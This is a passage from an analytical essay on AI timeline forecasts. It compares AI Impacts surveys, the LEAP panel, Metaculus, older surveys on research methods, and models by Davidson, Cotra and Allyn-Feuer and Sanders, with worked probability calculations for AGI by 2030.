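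There is no such list for an undiscovered algorithm, which might need one insight or twenty, and a researcher could have the first of them next month or in 2045. Byrnes also expects the research to look irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds, so on his view a lack of visible progress is no evidence that success is far away, which makes his claim very hard to test in advance.

His dates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that "probably" means 80%, spread evenly from mid-2030 to mid-2050, and that the remaining 20% is split equally between earlier and later dates. The chance by the end of 2030 is then about 12%. Someone who thinks his account of the brain has a 25% chance of being right, and that this route has no chance by then if he is wrong, would estimate 3%. Someone who thinks language models already contain the important part of the algorithm would estimate less than 1%, and no available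 measurement could settle the disagreement. About 3% is a reasonable middle figure, which puts brain-like algorithms between "very low" and "low".

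## Estimates from surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Nobody can measure how far away an undiscovered algorithm is, and even for programmes with plenty of data, the last step of an estimate is a judgement. One response is to combine many people's judgements. Survey researchers ask many specialists the same questions. The organisers of an expert panel question the same people repeatedly. On a forecasting platform, anyone can enter a forecast, revise it at any time and earn points for accuracy. The published number depends on what people believe and on how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers.

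### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading venues. Until 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 there have been six. The table combines results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last two columns give the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

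| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026, after removing people it had invited by mistake. This left 1,580 respondents, whose answers predate GPT-5 and everything released in 2026.

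A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question that year, 95% finished the survey. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 16% less likely than average to reply, and they expected HLMI sooner, so fuller participation might have produced a slightly earlier date.

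Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the sample, but most of the dates come from people who had given the matter little thought. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This leaves out some people with a financial interest in short timelines, but also some of the few who have seen unreleased systems.

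### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts asks about HLMI in two forms, and each respondent gets only one of them at random. In the fixed-probability form, people say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year form, they give the chance that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms tell them to assume that science continues without major disruption. These are the median answers from 2023, as reported by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

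| Fixed-probability form | Median | Fixed-year form | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the question. Those who had to name a year gave 20 years as the point where the chance reaches 50%, while those who had to name a probability gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. Because the assignment was random, the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference.

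To combine the two forms, the researchers turn each person's three answers into a complete curve. They use the gamma distribution, whose density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). For each respondent, they choose the shape k and scale θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If one person gave the median answers in the left half of the table, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years would fit them well, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. The curve would also give probabilities for years the researchers didn't ask about, such as about 16% by the end of 2030.

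The researchers then average all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The resulting curve reached 50% after 24 years, which gives the 2047 date. It would have reached 50% after 17 years using only the fixed-probability form of the question, and after 34 years using only the fixed-year form.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. In one extreme case Adamczewski found, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves hardly change the combined result, but the choice between mean and median changes it a lot. The median probability given for HLMI within ten years was 10%, but the mean was 18% because a minority gave very high probabilities. About one respondent in six said 50% or more, and at least as many said zero.

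A forecast for 2030 should therefore not start from the 50% date. On the combined curve for 2023, the chance of HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031, so these researchers gave it a little under a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That is surprisingly high for a group whose 50% date was 2047.

### Tasks and occupations

The forecast date for full automation of labour makes the 20% much harder to rely on. AI Impacts defines labour as fully automatable once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. HLMI requires the same for every task. Because occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 forecast for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The combined chance of full automation does not reach even 10% until 2037.

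Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected full automation so much later than HLMI. Before asking about full automation, they had asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led respondents to give later dates. Another possible reason is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. The gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey.

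Adamczewski argues that the two questions should count as measurements of the same thing. He merged them, used medians instead of means, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. News reports have mostly quoted only the HLMI date, which makes researchers look more confident and more united than they are.

A third method gave an earlier date than either question, with a median projection of 19 years. Grace's team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same speed.

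The change between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the questions stayed almost the same. The HLMI date barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The addition of more venues doesn't explain the jump, since respondents from the original two conferences and those from other venues gave very similar answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 in which the estimate from people who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, though this change was not statistically significant. So the shift to earlier dates began around the time of ChatGPT's release.

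Over the same period, respondents' forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, moved only one year earlier on average. Most of those tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. But ChatGPT may also have changed respondents' general impression of AI more than their views on particular abilities.

### The LEAP panel

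The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

The AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote, the institute describes the target differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so readers may not all have pictured the same thing.

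The question had two parts. Panellists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens at all. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047. The institute's own heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to read as a 50% chance by 2050. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply the two parts:

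| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2058. Multiplying medians is an approximation, because the median respondent may differ between the two questions, but it is much more accurate than ignoring the first answer. Ranking people by the conditional year can even put them in the wrong order. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance this century, but thinks it will probably come early if it comes, might name 2035. That person would look far more optimistic than the panel while giving AGI only a 5% chance by 2035.

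The table has no estimate for 2030. If the 20% chance by 2039 were spread evenly over the years from 2026, about 7% would fall before the end of 2030. The true figure is probably lower, since most forecasters assign less probability to the next few years than to the years after them.

The dates are later than they would be under a more ordinary definition, because the question requires the AI to match strong professionals in every listed occupation and most of the panel to agree that it does. Observers still disagree about GPT-6 Astra, so the panel could take some time to agree even after an AI reaches that level.

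The panel's forecast of nearer events is also a reason for caution. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of three to four hours at that success rate, and if the trend of doubling every four months continued, AI would pass eight hours during 2026. The experts were therefore expecting a sharp slowdown or giving the trend little weight. Anyone who trusts the trend has a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does.

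A median also does not show how much the members disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

### How a vote share became a probability

LEAP's best-known result about 2030 came from its first wave, in summer 2025, and the institute initially reported it wrongly. Panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The "moderate" scenario lies in between.

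The institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute then announced as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress. But the figure is a predicted vote share, which can be very different from a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

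If P is a respondent's probability that rapid progress happens, a is the share of panellists who would then recognise it as rapid, and b is the share who would choose "rapid" even if it had not happened, the predicted share is

P × a + (1 − P) × b

If the predicted share is 23% and the panel would always be unanimous and right (a = 100%, b = 0), P is also 23%. P falls to 19% if a = 80% and b = 10%, and to under 8% if a = 60% and b = 20%. The survey did not measure a or b, so nobody can calculate P from the published answers.

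The institute had corrected both its report and its announcement by early December 2025, after criticism from readers, among them the blogger titotal. The updated *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The three scenarios are also a poor scale for measuring expectations, because anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and some panellists thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario.

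The 80% from the eighth wave does not have this fault, because the institute asked for a probability, although it was the probability that a majority of the panel would agree.

### Metaculus

Metaculus members assign probabilities to a range of possible dates, and the site combines their forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder "general" AI, from about 1,900. The combined forecasts therefore put the chance of reaching the easier target by the end of 2030 above 50%, and the chance of reaching the harder one by then below 50%.

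The dates are four years apart because the questions use different tests. A system could meet the easier question's criteria while still lacking lasting memory and making mistakes in ordinary office work. The harder question also requires robotic skill, so October 2032 may be later than the same forecasters' date for purely cognitive AGI. Because the tests are listed precisely, somebody must also combine the abilities in a single system and show that it passes. AI companies have little commercial reason to do this when one of the tests is an old Atari game.

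Grace and colleagues quote Metaculus medians of 2039 from 2023 and 2031 from 2025, apparently for the harder question. If so, the forecast moved eight years earlier in two years, then stayed there or moved slightly later over the next year, while AI systems saturated several difficult benchmarks. Forecasters may have expected roughly that much progress, or they may now see robotics as the obstacle. The median alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

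Metaculus forecasters give an earlier date than LEAP or AI Impacts participants, but they answered a different question at a different time, and anyone may join Metaculus. The earlier date therefore doesn't show that they are more optimistic about the technology. A fair comparison would require all three groups to forecast the same target.

### Older surveys about which approach would succeed

Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive do not identify the method that will produce it. Two surveys from before the era of large language models did cover methods, and their results suggest how well specialists can identify a successful programme in advance.

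In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the options for the first AGI were neural networks, evolutionary learning, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, a large hand-written knowledge base, and a design that integrates several of these. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an early summary, gives no percentages but says that probability theory had more support than any other single technique, and that no single technique had more than a few backers. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) confirms that a majority preferred an integrated design.

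The respondents also doubted that $100 billion a year would help much. Several thought it would slow research down, and many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. The most capable systems since then have come from neural networks and enormous spending. The phrase "integrated design" deserves little credit as a prediction because it could describe almost any large system, including a language model with tools, search and reinforcement learning.

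For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 replied, from four sources: a conference on the philosophy of AI, two AGI conferences, a Greek association of AI researchers, and a list of the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that "might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and ticked nearly five on average.

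| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Architectures that integrate several mental abilities | 42% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Systems with a body | 35% |
| Another method, which nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29% |
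| Another method, which some researcher already knows | 24% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |
| Swarm intelligence | 14% |
| Robotics | 4% |
| Bayesian networks | 3% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the three ingredients of pretraining, came fourth, fifth and sixth. That is a respectable result, since most people did not yet know what the combination could do. But more respondents chose cognitive science, which has contributed much less to today's leading systems. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress, was not on the list. These comparisons are with the methods that have led progress so far, because AGI has not clearly arrived by any route.

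The groups differed significantly on only one approach, whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI conference participants selected, compared with 0% of the most-cited authors.

Some answers look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two said that the chance of HLMI would never reach even 10%. Most of the others must have contradicted themselves or left the date blank.

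In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, under the easier of their definitions. They also checked whether respondents who favoured a particular approach expected HLMI sooner or later, and found no relevant correlation. Respondents evidently did not base their dates on how far their preferred method still had to go. If people today answer the same way, we can learn little about individual programmes from their dates.

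### What recent surveys do not ask

Since then, hardly anyone has asked researchers how likely a named programme is to succeed. The AAAI survey asked only whether scaling up "current AI approaches" would work, without a date or a probability. AI Impacts asks whether technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "about even", but respondents had to assume that HLMI already existed, so the answer does not show whether automated research would produce it. LEAP's eighth wave came closer by asking what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary of the main findings omits the answers.

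In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether current methods were enough to reach AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

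In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% of respondents must have believed this and also that AGI needs a breakthrough. For those people, doubt about current methods is compatible with a short timeline. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about ten points even if respondents were chosen at random, and the phrase "current methods" is as vague as the AAAI survey's wording.

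A more useful survey would ask for the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, then ask what that chance would be if all work on one programme stopped. Suppose a researcher answers 30%, then 28% without world models and 8% without reinforcement learning. Stopping work on world models would lower the forecast by 2 percentage points, and stopping work on reinforcement learning would lower it by 22. These reductions need not add up to 30, so the method works even if programmes overlap. Without such answers, surveys can put an upper limit on the chance of AGI by any route but cannot confirm a "high" or "medium-high" rating for a particular one.

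## Estimates calculated from models

Survey respondents rarely give their reasoning, so readers can't tell which part of it to change when new evidence arrives. Modellers have to write down their assumptions, and readers can replace any they dispute. The resulting estimates still differ widely, with three well-known calculations putting the chance of very powerful AI within about two decades at anywhere from 0.4% to about 50%.

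### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has still not arrived. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

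He treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If 1/a is the chance that seemed reasonable for the first year, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

1/(a + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

k/(a + n + k − 1)

With a = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no knowledge of the subject. Davidson rejects it because it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. He instead chooses a by comparing AGI with other technologies. Scientists sometimes reach very ambitious goals within decades. In 1930 they did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. He would therefore have given AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which means that a should be no more than about 1,000. But inventions that transform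 all of work and society are rare. He counts only two, farming and the Industrial Revolution, and concludes that a should be at least 100. His preferred value is 300.

If 2026 counts as a failure, there have been 70 failed years. With a = 300, the chance of AGI in the five years from 2027 to 2031 is 5/374, or 1.3%. The 70 failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to be very hard learns little from a few decades without it. They are therefore weak evidence against AGI arriving soon.

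Davidson also counts trials by effort instead of time. The number of researchers in a scientific field typically grows by about 4% a year, so he treats each 4% increase in AI researchers as one trial. He estimates that their number grows by 11% a year, or 2.75 trials. For computing power, a trial is a 20% increase in the compute used for the largest systems. That compute has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is about seven trials a year.

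The table gives the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2031, assuming that the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year since 1956 and that the compute used has grown by a factor of about 10²⁰.

| Chance assumed for the first trial | Trials counted in years | In researchers | In compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

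Davidson averaged many versions of his model, using weights he set by intuition, and included a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

These figures leave out all evidence of how capable AI systems are. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the work, Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. Since then, such evidence has mostly suggested that the figures are too low.

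The result works best as a starting point. Suppose someone begins with a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2031, and thinks the progress of the past five years was five times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Their odds rise from 6:94 to 30:94, or about 24%. Most of that 24% comes from the factor of five, which is a judgement about current systems.

### Compute needed and compute affordable

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called anchors. One was the computation a person's brain does while they grow up, and another was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others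 were the compute needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, on tasks where it takes seconds, hours or years to find out whether an attempt has worked. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

The result is a probability distribution over the compute needed with 2020's algorithms. Cotra compared it with the effective compute available in each year:

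effective compute = money spent on the largest training run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that it requires no more than that year's effective compute.

In 2020 the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose the requirement is most likely to be around 10³⁵, or twelve factors of ten more, with a 10% chance that it is at most six factors of ten above GPT-3 and a 10% chance that it is more than eighteen above. With a bell-shaped distribution, two constant growth rates give:

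| Growth in effective compute | Factors of ten gained by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 5.6 | 8% | About 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 10.3 | 36% | About 2032 |

The distribution is invented. The growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which reports that Cotra's model used roughly the lower rate and that Epoch AI's data show the higher one.

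Cotra's own median was about 2050, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. In 2022 she revised her estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most of AI research, because the rest would follow quickly. She had also underestimated the compute a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

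In her revised figures, the chance per year drops from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. She explained that developers can increase spending quickly only while it is still small. Many more possible requirements come within reach each year during this spending boom than after it. Readers objected that nobody can know the boom will end around 2040, so the decline should be more gradual.

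### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 analysis of a later model by Davidson. Davidson's model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median estimate from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that both models had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of compute. Their largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% they assumed. A smaller error was leaving out the lengthening of training runs.

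Cotra had said that this was the input she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match the best system of 2012 had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time, all between six and eight months. According to the essay, progress was slower on the image task because it was easy and offered little room for further gains, whereas the most advanced models still offered a lot. In the example above, correcting this input alone raises growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year and moves the 50% date from 2042 to 2033.

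Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for AGI when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it. Nobody has confirmed that date. Researchers can check growth in compute against records, but they cannot check how much compute AGI requires until somebody builds it. The essay rejects the 2050s mainly because forecasters now expect AGI sooner, so it tests one forecast against others. The 2030 date also depends on continued fast growth, but money, text and electricity are becoming harder to find in the necessary amounts.

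Some critics had identified real weaknesses at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly researched inputs, such as algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates. Giving equal weight to both growth rates in the example would raise the chance by 2030 from 8% to 22%.

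The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant, but no such method has replaced deep learning so far. The choice of anchors also mattered less than those arguing about it suggested, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out. AI Futures Project avoids anchors by basing its compute requirement on METR's time horizons.

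### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten conditions and estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met. Multiplying the estimates gives the chance that all ten are met:

| Condition | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
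| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

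The last five conditions have a combined chance of 38%, so even if all those disasters were certain not to happen, the chance of AGI would be only 1.1%. The most demanding condition is cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. They also allow for AGI needing far less computation than a brain, or far more.

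"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates the chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and is already in use on a large scale. AI as intelligent as people that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run, so the title is easy to misread as a forecast that AGI will not exist by 2043. Without the conditions on cost, robots, and chips and power, the paper's other probabilities multiply to about 9%.

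### Linked steps and alternative routes

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps. Suppose the figures were instead overall averages across two equally likely futures. The first five steps have chances of 95%, 75%, 31%, 95% and 87% in a fast future, and 25%, 5%, 1%, 25% and 5% in a slow one. The averages match the table, but the chance of success at all five is now about 9%, because success at one step makes the fast future more likely. Multiplying this by the same 38% for the last five steps gives 3.4% instead of 0.4%. If all ten steps were linked as strongly as possible, the overall chance would be 16%, the lowest single figure in the table.

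If there were a 30% chance of getting round the cost condition when the expected route failed, the probability of that step would rise from 16% to 41%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 1.0%. A similar chance of getting round the learning condition as well would raise the final estimate to 1.5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They say they chose steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that their estimate for each step assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they expect a world close to transformative AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but to face a higher risk of war and strict regulation.

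One critic thought the estimate still broke a single achievement into several. Ted Sanders answered that the 60% for algorithms is the chance of AI that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. This clarification strengthens the objection, because an algorithm that fits the description already learns reasonably quickly and is unlikely to be hopelessly expensive to run. The next two conditions should therefore have high probabilities once the first is met. Raising the learning condition to 100% would bring the final figure to 1.0%, and also raising the cost condition to 50% would bring it to 3.1%.

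The critic also doubted that learning time could be an obstacle, since developers can train thousands of copies of an AI at once. Sanders agreed for tasks that a computer can simulate with little computation. For other work, he thought that waiting for real-world feedback would limit the speed of learning, as it has for self-driving cars, and that an AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. He was open to a higher figure for this step and called figures above 60% for algorithms completely reasonable.

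They disagreed most sharply about brains. The critic said the estimate of the brain's computation implied that GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons, which it clearly did not. Sanders denied believing this, since the essay allows AI to be much more efficient than a brain. But the cost figure still depends on how likely such efficiency is, and the performance of existing models is better evidence of that than the chemistry of neurons.

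### What has happened since 2023

The clearest change is in algorithms. AI can now do multi-hour software projects and produce new mathematical proofs, which it could not do when the essay appeared. The essay's claim that nobody could make a simulated worm crawl is also out of date. These results justify a figure above 60%, but not certainty, because lasting learning remains unsolved. The learning condition has changed less. Developers now run enormous numbers of practice attempts in parallel, but mostly on tasks that a computer can check.

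The evidence on cost and chips is encouraging but hard to convert into a probability. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, had reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in one quarter, double the computing power shipped the quarter before. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If AGI needs 10²⁰ operations a second to do one person's work, the quarter's shipments could replace about 20 people, or about 200,000 if it needs 10,000 times less. The chance of making enough chips therefore depends heavily on how the previous condition is met, and a small improvement in efficiency would not be enough.

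Robots have improved, but in recent laboratory tests their planners still often fail to move a cup or a box. Companies paused some AI training in 2026, so deliberate delay is possible, though a short pause matters little when the deadline is 2043. Chip shipments have risen, so war has not cut off the supply. If the essay's 30% risk of derailment by war were spread evenly over the period, the years already passed without it would raise the chance of avoiding it from 70% to only about 75%.

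If these events raise the figures for algorithms, cost and chips to 85%, 50% and 70%, and the others stay the same, the result is 2.7%. That is nearly seven times the original but still low, mostly because the target requires cheap robots, mass production and seventeen more years without a major disruption. This estimate is a poor guide to whether an expensive system that matches people at cognitive work will exist by 2030.

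### One figure for the whole field

None of these calculations provides much evidence about which research programme will succeed. Davidson's formula could take a separate start date for each programme, but the result would depend only on the programme's age and assumed difficulty. With a = 50 and a start in 2012, deep learning would have a 7.4% chance of producing general intelligence in the next five years, and so would any other programme that began in 2012 and seemed equally hard, even if it had produced nothing since.

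Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford to train a large enough neural network. The model applies much better to large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning than to Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which might run on one gaming graphics card. That much compute has been affordable for years, but researchers still lack the idea they need to build the algorithm, and forecasts of chip prices can't be used to predict when they will find it.

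Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deliberately avoid choosing a method, so their 60% estimate for algorithms covers all lines of research together. Rating a single programme would require deciding how much of that 60% belongs to it, which would again require judging the programme's own results.

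## Why one assessor says high and another medium-high

One person gives general intelligence by the end of 2030 a 77% chance and another gives it 58%. They may disagree about only one thing. To find it, it helps to split the forecast into three probabilities:

- c is the chance that progress and investment continue without a long interruption.
- s is the chance that, if they do, current methods are enough by the date.
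- f is the chance that, if current methods are not enough, researchers find the missing idea and scale it up in time.

The overall chance is

c × [s + (1 − s) × f]

"Current methods" here means large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and the agents built from them. Candidates for the missing idea include world models, continual learning, program synthesis and brain-like algorithms. Automated AI research could raise s or f, since agents might refine existing methods or discover new ones.

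The three assessors in this table are invented, and so are their figures:

| Assessor | c | s | f | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "high" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 77% |
| Says "medium-high" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Sceptic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 13% |

The first two assessors differ only on whether current methods are enough. Their values of s differ by 35 points but their forecasts by only 19, because a new idea could still succeed where current methods fail. The sceptic doubts both current methods and the search for a replacement, and the second doubt lowers the forecast about as much as the first. Raising only the sceptic's s to 0.4 would bring the forecast to 39%, and raising only f to 0.4 would bring it to 41%.

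People who agree on the overall chance can still rate a programme differently. Suppose a laboratory gives a language model lasting memory. One assessor counts that as current methods succeeding, and another as a new idea. The first might use s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, and the second s = 0.4 and f = 0.4. Both get 58% overall, but the first gives current methods a 54% chance of producing general intelligence and the second gives them 36%, so they would probably choose different words for the programme.

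### RAND's types of forecaster

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three types, one of which covers a wide range of views:

| Type | Main belief | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs are enough, with small improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Deep learning needs specific new ideas | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
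| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | AGI may come early but will spread slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Scaling maximalists have a high s. Paradigm-shift advocates have a low s and disagree among themselves about f. Economic sceptics can hold any view on s or f, because their doubts are about what happens after the technology exists. Sarma and colleagues give Dario Amodei as an example of a scaling maximalist and place Gary Marcus towards the sceptical end of the paradigm-shift group.

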